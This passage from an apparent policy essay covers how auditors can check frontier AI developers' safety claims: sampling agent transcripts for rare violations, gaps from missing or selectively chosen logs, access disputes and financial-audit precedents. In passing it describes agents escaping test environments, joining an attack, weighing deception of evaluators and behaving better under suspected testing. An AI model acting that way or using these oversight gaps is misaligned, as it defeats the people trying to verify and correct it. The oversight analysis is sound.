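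The auditor still has to show that the program catches 80%. Dubois and colleagues tested a program that looked for agents refusing to do hacking exercises. Its labels matched a researcher's for 99% of 400 transcripts. They had first tried searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed some clear refusals because the models phrased them in so many ways.

Refusals are also much more common than the violations in this example. A random set of 400 transcripts would probably contain no violations, so it could not show how many the program misses. Dubois and colleagues suggest using artificial examples when a category is rare. If the program caught 40 of 50 artificial violations, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 67%, and the auditor would then need to screen about 44,700 runs. Real violations may also be harder to spot than artificial ones. Dubois and colleagues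 also recommend checking a sample of what the program did not flag, but they leave open how large such tests should be.

### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each run independently, which matters when incidents occur in clusters. Suppose the developer's agents completed a million runs in the quarter, in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and each batch shared a task. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, those runs would include 100 violations. Even if all 100 happened in one batch, a sample of 29,956 runs drawn one by one from the full register would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

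But the developer may find it easier to retrieve transcripts by the batch. An auditor who accepted 30 complete batches would have slightly more transcripts and only a 3% chance of getting the bad batch. Taking 30 runs from every batch would involve the same number of transcripts and restore the chance to about 95%. The auditor would have to know which runs belong together to do this. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes that logs identify the task or group of agents that each run shares with others.

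Clusters also make the next quarter harder to predict. A million runs on 1,000 tasks provide much less evidence about an unfamiliar task than a million runs on a million tasks. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, so a developer could go from almost no violations to hundreds in a few days.

Missing logs can make the result meaningless. If 1% of the million transcripts are missing, the auditor cannot see 10,000 runs, and all 100 violations could be among them. *CatchBench* (2026), a test of methods for detecting agents' failures, states, "The record bounds the audit." Runs may be left out for innocent reasons. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, which makes sense when measuring how well agents do a task. In a safety audit, the same step could remove a run that staff stopped because the agent was attacking something.

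A developer that chooses the sample can leave out the bad runs, and a larger sample won't correct for that. The auditor should get the register of runs first, choose runs from it at random, and only then ask for the transcripts. It should also compare the register with a separate record, such as bills for computing power, in case some runs are missing from both the register and the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs and accounting for computing power to detect withheld information, though they consider the accounting technically difficult.

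When the surviving logs cover too few of the situations that matter, the auditor could ask for new runs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that directs a limited number of test runs towards situations that an agent often meets but its logs rarely include. In a simple grid world, this reduced the error in estimates of the agent's performance by orders of magnitude. It also worked in simulations of lunar landing and driving. But the method estimates average performance, and the paper leaves unusually bad outcomes to future work, so it may be of little help with a violation that happens once in 10,000 runs. A frontier model may also behave better in new runs because it suspects a test.

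The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a violation. If an agent tries to open a forbidden file and the system blocks it, the developer could say that nothing happened outside the agent's permissions, while the auditor could say that the agent acted outside them and the safeguard worked. When the result depends on finding no violations, one disputed transcript can decide the audit. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* would have the log separate attempts that took effect from those that did not, so the auditor can report both rates.

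Harder cases need several readers. Dubois and colleagues warn that people often disagree when a label requires judgement, and recommend that readers not know which result the researchers expect. An agent's reasoning adds another difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent which considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it. Considering deception does not violate the permissions claim, but a safety auditor would want to know about it and should record it separately.

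The two sides may even dispute what counts as a "run". If an agent makes 100 attempts at each task and the developer counts every attempt as a run, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per run is about 1 in 100 per task. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* avoids this problem by counting all the attempts at a result as one episode when the agent normally works that way. The auditor should settle the definition before reading any transcripts, because afterwards each side will know which definition helps it.

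### Whether an audit should borrow litigation's limits

Developers have good reasons to want limits like those in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. Audits also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits divert staff from safety work. The people who can explain an alert to an auditor are often the ones who are supposed to fix the problem behind it.

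Privacy is another reason. A sample of 300,000 transcripts could contain a lot about customers who don't know an audit is taking place. Employees would also be affected if an auditor could read any message. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. An untargeted search of messages one year might therefore leave the auditor with little useful evidence the next.

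In a lawsuit, the judge can compare each request with the complaint. But an auditor has no complaint to work from, and part of its job is to find problems that nobody has noticed.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion about a company even when its findings about what it examined are correct. The auditor may examine a well-controlled public model while a riskier version runs internally. The settings may change after the audit, or components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The company may protect its public product well but its model weights badly. An audit of only OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

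Similarly, an auditor who looked only at the permissions claim could confirm it without noticing that the permissions were far too broad. For example, an agent allowed to delete any file in the company would still be within its permissions if it deleted the wrong one.

The factors judges use to assess proportionality also fit audits poorly. A judge can compare the cost of a search with the amount in dispute, but an audit has no such amount. If the auditor used the cost of a catastrophe instead, almost any search would seem justified, and the developer could fairly object that this was no limit. An audit is more like an agency's investigation, since American judges let the FTC demand records just to make sure that nothing is wrong. But the FTC is a public body that answers to courts and Congress, which is a reason to give it more freedom than a private auditing firm.

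It therefore makes sense for safety audits to borrow the proportionality limit but loosen the relevance limit. A developer should be able to insist on providing a sample when that would answer the auditor's question, or a document instead of an interview. It should not be able to refuse a record merely because the auditor cannot yet point to a suspected violation. A record should count as relevant if it bears on any part of the standard the auditor is checking, such as the developer's whole safety framework.

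This still leaves problems that the framework does not cover. The auditor could reserve some time for them, perhaps 100 hours of a 1,000-hour audit. The share is arbitrary, but a fixed number of hours limits the burden on the developer without limiting what the auditor may look for. Brundage and colleagues similarly defend loosely structured testing of models because it can reveal failures that a standard procedure misses.

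A developer that objects to the burden should also have to support the objection with evidence, as the dispute over whether OpenAI could search its ChatGPT logs suggests. If a search is expensive only because the developer keeps its logs badly, the expense should count for less, since otherwise a developer could reduce its auditor's access by keeping worse records. Gomez and colleagues point out that automated systems, although costly to build, can supply evidence continuously without repeated requests to staff.

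### Referees, random checks and searches on site

The auditor and the developer will still disagree about some requests, and neither can be trusted to judge its own case. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid, independent mediation for disputes over the "scope or burden" of a request, and arbitration for any that remain. Similarly, American judges can appoint an outsider, called a special master, to handle complicated disputes about evidence.

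The two sides in an audit could name a neutral referee in their contract, before either knows which records will be embarrassing. The referee would read a disputed record privately and ask which part of the claim it bears on and whether a less burdensome or less sensitive record would do. Three working days should be enough for a single document. The contract should also let the auditor read the record on the developer's premises if the referee misses the deadline, because otherwise the developer could benefit from delay.

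A referee would need to understand agent logs and have no stake in the result. Few people meet both conditions, because many experts have worked for developers or evaluators. If the developer alone paid the referee and could replace it, the referee would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hoping for another contract. To avoid this, the two sides could share the cost and appoint the referee for several years. The referee's power would come only from the contract, so a developer could still defy a ruling, but it would then have to explain why it had rejected the decision of a referee it helped choose.

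A developer knows what the auditor plans to examine and can tidy it up beforehand. Random checks outside the agreed scope address this weakness. Suppose the developer has 200 internal systems outside the scope, and the auditor picks 10 at random for a brief check. If 10 of the 200 have a serious problem, the auditor has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing widespread carelessness than at finding one hidden system. They may still discourage a developer from hiding one, particularly if they happen every year at short notice. The developer can limit the burden by capping the number of checks and the hours spent on each.

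An auditor could also search records on the developer's premises without copying them. This addresses the objection that the records might leak, and it makes a broad search easier to accept. It does less to reduce the burden, since somebody still has to prepare the system and remove material that the auditor may not see, such as privileged messages. It may not satisfy privacy concerns either, because the auditor still reads people's messages. For very sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system analyse the material and give the auditor only a summary or result. The auditor would then have to test that system for mistakes, much as it would test an automated screen.

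When an auditor searches records on site, the developer's log of the clean-room session protects against theft but also reveals what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments for testing models to prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The referee could reconcile these aims by holding the search log and letting the developer see it only if there were signs of a leak. The log would also let another auditor repeat the searches, which matters when nobody has copies of the records.

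Finally, the auditor should keep a written log of refusals, like the lists of withheld documents that lawyers exchange in lawsuits. Each entry would describe the record requested, the part of the claim it concerned, the developer's reason for refusing, any substitute it offered and the referee's ruling. Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report disclose which risks or types of information the audit excluded, and whether it excluded them because the company had denied access. A reader could then tell whether an auditor who found no violations had examined a complete sample or only the transcripts the developer was willing to show.

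The log takes little effort to keep, and it discourages weak excuses because the developer has to put each one in writing. An entry can describe a record in general terms if a full description would reveal a secret. But the log can include only records that the auditor knew to ask for. If a developer never mentions an internal model, the auditor won't request its transcripts and the log will show no refusal. The auditor's best chances of learning about that model are the comparison with computing bills, a random check or an employee who speaks up.

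## What an auditor can do when access is refused

An auditor can log refusals so that readers know what it couldn't see, but it still has to decide what it can conclude without those records. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this decision. A listed company that obstructs its auditor may also be unable to file valid accounts, while an AI developer that obstructs a safety auditor risks much less.

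### Qualifying, disclaiming and withdrawing

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps an auditor from getting the evidence it needs to reach a conclusion. The client may impose it, or it may result from circumstances such as poor record-keeping. The main American rules are in *AS 3105*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies.

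The standard lets the auditor report a scope limitation in a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the possible effects of a particular gap, or in a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. A qualification may be enough if a company can't supply audited figures for one foreign affiliate. The auditor should disclaim if the company never counted its stock and has lost the records of what its property cost. The auditor should also ordinarily disclaim when the client itself imposes a significant restriction, probably because the client may withhold the most damaging records.

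Auditors in many other countries follow an international standard, ISA 705, which covers the same types of opinion and is reproduced in *ISA 705 Revised* by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA. Under ISA 705, an auditor who meets a restriction must first ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for other evidence. If there is none, and the gap could affect the accounts so widely that a qualified opinion would understate the problem, the auditor should withdraw where the law allows, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under a companion standard, ISA 210, auditors should not accept an audit if management's proposed restrictions would force them to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires the audit.

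An audit can be narrow without having a scope limitation, which arises when the auditor can't get evidence it needs. An auditor hired to report only on a company's balance sheet can give a clean opinion if it sees everything it needs for the balance sheet. The review of the Hugging Face attack was narrow and also had a scope limitation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the company's safeguards, and the missing timestamps limited the evidence on a question they had agreed to answer.

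### Why listed companies rarely refuse

An auditor who is refused a document by a company listed in the United States can usually get it by threatening to disclaim. Listed companies must file audited accounts every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Accounts with a disclaimer, or with an opinion qualified because of a scope limitation, do not meet this requirement, and a company that files them is treated much like one that has missed its deadline. It can lose access to a faster procedure for selling new shares, its stock exchange can start to delist it, and lenders whose contracts require audited accounts may demand repayment.

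A company that replaces its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious disagreement about the scope of the audit. The former auditor must then state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

Congress added a further protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and other companies. Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's rule under this section covers improper pressure to skip a procedure that auditing standards require. Openly refusing to hand over a file doesn't necessarily break the rule, because the auditor knows the file is missing and can disclaim an opinion. Section 303 is aimed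 at conduct such as handing over an altered file, which leaves the auditor unaware that anything is wrong.

Financial auditors sometimes have to report to the regulator as well. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what that report says.

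### Audits of large online platforms

The closest precedent in technology is the annual audit that Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DSA auditors, like auditors of AI developers, have to judge how a company manages risks that are hard to measure.

Auditors of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act have a broader right of access on paper than an Illinois auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that a platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, computer systems, testing environments, staff, premises and any relevant subcontractors. Platforms may not interfere with the auditor's choice of samples, and the auditor's duty of confidentiality must not harm the audit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission,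 2023) also requires the platform and the auditor to agree in writing on how to request data and settle disputes. Article 37 of the Act forbids platforms to hamper or unduly influence the audit, and a violation can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The auditor gives a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute certainty, it must explain why.

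KPMG, which carries out some Digital Services Act audits, examined 23 reports from the second annual round in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Nineteen overall opinions were negative, one was positive and one was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. For the first round, the same study counts 16 negative opinions out of 19 (84%). An earlier KPMG article, which included qualified opinions, counted 18.

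These totals make compliance look worse than the detailed results do. In the second round, only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% in the first. But platforms have many obligations, and one with 50, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, would have about a 95% chance of a negative opinion overall. An AI audit that used the same rule might fail nearly every developer, and readers would have to look at the individual conclusions to find the serious problems.

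### Why auditors disclaimed

Few of the published gaps in audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came from a platform refusing access. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, in the first round, the accounting firm EY left 14 of Facebook's obligations unaudited and KPMG left out six of TikTok's. The European Commission was investigating both platforms on those subjects. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limitations.

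The audit firms skipped obligations that the Commission was investigating because it might hold significant evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the firms were also following guidance from their industry group, and suspects that they feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip an obligation because it is under investigation, and that an audit would be most useful for these obligations.

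Holznagel has the better argument. An auditor can never rule out that somebody else knows more, and it could state a conclusion based on the evidence it has while warning readers about the investigation. The firms also treated the problem inconsistently. KPMG found that in the second round, the Commission's investigations led one auditor to give X a negative overall opinion even though it had reached no negative conclusions, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. If safety auditors also skipped subjects under investigation, the first audits of OpenAI and Anthropic might leave out their agents' escapes, which regulators are already investigating.

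Auditors of Zalando, an online fashion shop, could not reach conclusions on several obligations because they had too little evidence, according to KPMG. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that they had been kept or even existed. X also told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks of its data practices, but never produced the assessment. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks.

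An auditor that asks only for what the company has already prepared will seldom be refused, so the small number of reported refusals doesn't show that access was good. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing.

### What a refusal would cost an AI developer

The table compares the two older systems with the Illinois audits that start in 2028.

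| | Accounts of a US listed company | Large platform under the DSA | Frontier developer in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the report explain missing evidence? | Yes | Yes | Not expressly; it must describe the nature of the information reviewed |
| Who receives the full report? | The public | The Commission and a national regulator; the public version may have redactions | The developer; the state and the public receive a redacted version |
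| What does a disclaimer trigger? | The company's annual filing is deficient | Nothing automatic, though a regulator may investigate | Nothing automatic, though the attorney general may sue |
| Does the auditor have to report violations to a regulator? | Yes, for some serious illegal acts that the company won't correct | No separate duty, but the regulators receive the report | No |
| Must the company explain a change of auditor? | It must disclose disagreements about scope | No | No |

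An Illinois auditor may still have to explain missing evidence, because the Act requires it to follow generally accepted auditing standards. That phrase usually refers to standards for financial audits, but other standards have similar rules about missing evidence. Most DSA auditors used ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking non-financial information. Under it, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. An Illinois auditor could reasonably follow ISAE 3000 too, but no professional body could punish an AI specialist outside the accounting profession for ignoring it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to enforce such standards.

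The auditor can also go further than a disclaimer by reporting the refusal, along with the developer's reasons, as a deviation from section 10 of the Illinois Act. That section includes the right of access, so a developer that withholds necessary transcripts arguably deviates from it, and the auditor must report material deviations. The developer could reply that the transcripts were not "reasonably necessary", but the dispute would then appear in a report that goes to the attorney general, and the developer would find it hard to justify redacting the fact that it had refused.

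Such a report might not lead anyone to act. The attorney general can seek the Act's limited penalties but doesn't have to. Even under the DSA, a negative audit doesn't automatically lead to enforcement. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, but it may reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. The EU's AI Act requires no annual audit of frontier models, so the Commission would have to demand the missing records itself.

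No insurer, lender or investor is publicly known to have penalised a developer over a limited safety audit. They could do so by contract. For example, an insurer could cover damage by AI agents only while the developer has an audit without significant gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments clarify which AI risks insurers cover and require frontier audits when they buy AI systems. Anthropic's planned share offering would not by itself give a safety auditor the powers of a financial one. Section 303 protects accountants who audit or review a company's accounts, and a safety auditor's disclaimer would not invalidate those accounts. But investors might sue Anthropic for misleading them if it told them it had passed a safety audit and left out a major disclaimer.

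The Illinois Act neither requires nor expressly permits an auditor to report a refusal directly to the attorney general, and a confidentiality clause in the contract might seem to forbid it. An individual auditor could perhaps rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who report suspected violations to officials, since refusing access could be a violation. But that law does not settle whether the audit firm would break its contract by reporting, so the firm should insist on a clause that lets it report refusals to the state.

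### The same audit with two conclusions

Suppose a developer's framework promises that its monitors will alert staff within an hour whenever an agent leaves its test environment. In 2028 the developer records 12 such incidents. It gives the auditor its monitoring procedures and its own report on each incident, but withholds every transcript. An auditor could write a clean conclusion:

> The developer complied in all material respects with its commitment to detect agents that leave their test environments. We examined its monitoring procedures and its reports on all 12 incidents in 2028. In each case, the monitors alerted staff within one hour.

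A properly limited conclusion would read:

> The developer refused our requests for the agents' transcripts from all 12 incidents in 2028, and we found no other reliable evidence of when each agent left its test environment. We therefore could not test the developer's commitment that its monitors would alert staff within one hour, and we express no conclusion on whether it complied.

If an auditor issues a clean report without seeing the transcript, it presents the developer's claim as its own finding. The incident reports may state that an agent got out at 2 p.m. and that the alert came at 2:40, but the transcript could show that the agent had been out since the previous day. In a limited report, the auditor tells readers that nobody independent has checked the claim. The auditor isn't accusing the developer of breaking its promise, since every incident report may be accurate.

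The sentence about procedures also makes the clean version sound more thorough than it was. The PCAOB tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the procedures they performed, because the list may overshadow the disclaimer. An Illinois auditor can't fully follow this advice because it must describe the information it reviewed, but it can put that description in a separate part of the report.

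If a developer withholds the transcript of one minor incident and supplies the other 11, a qualified conclusion might be fair. The auditor should then write that the developer complied "except for the possible effects" of what the missing transcript might show. Writing "except for the limitation on our work" would direct attention to the auditor's difficulties rather than to what might be wrong at the developer. The auditor should also avoid writing "subject to the information provided to us, the developer complied". The PCAOB rejects "subject to" as neither clear nor forceful enough, and a hurried reader would remember only that the developer complied.

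The auditor might not need to limit its conclusion if it could find substitute evidence. For example, network records from an independent cloud company might show when each agent first connected to an outside system. But if the developer had deleted the transcripts under a routine policy, the auditor would still lack that evidence. The PCAOB likewise recognizes that a client's policy on keeping records can cause a scope limitation.

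### When the auditor wants to keep the client

An auditor may know which conclusion is right and still prefer the other one, because the developer pays its fee and decides whether to rehire it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so a serious dispute could have cost Andersen far more than one audit fee.

The DSA bars firms that sold a platform other services in the previous 12 months from auditing it. It also bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules did not stop X from replacing FTI. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation and no negative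 conclusion on any others. X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes. FTI had also been more lenient than the Commission on one point, finding that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, while the Commission's preliminary view was that it did not. But other auditors can see that the firm whose findings on risk were the most critical lost its client after one year.

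The loss could be larger for a safety auditor. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million a year, so a firm that expects to keep a developer for ten years has about $10 million at stake. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on results does not protect that income, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire someone else next year. There are only a few frontier developers, so a firm that loses one client cannot easily replace it.

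An auditor worried about this can agree to a narrow question at the start, which avoids the problem without requiring it to write anything false. If the contract asks only whether the developer has a procedure for responding to incidents, the auditor doesn't need the transcripts, so the developer refuses nothing and the report contains no scope limitation. Under EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, for example, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY said that Meta's own definition of a duty was inadequate. The contract for a voluntary review can substitute an easier subject, but a contract for an Illinois audit can't lawfully do so because the Act sets the subject.

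Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and developers to accept standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors' pay less dependent on the companies they audit. A state could copy the rule for listed companies by requiring a developer that changes its safety auditor to disclose any dispute over access, and the former auditor to reply publicly. It could also require developers to appoint each auditor for several years, so that a firm that declines to give an opinion in its first year still has work in the second.
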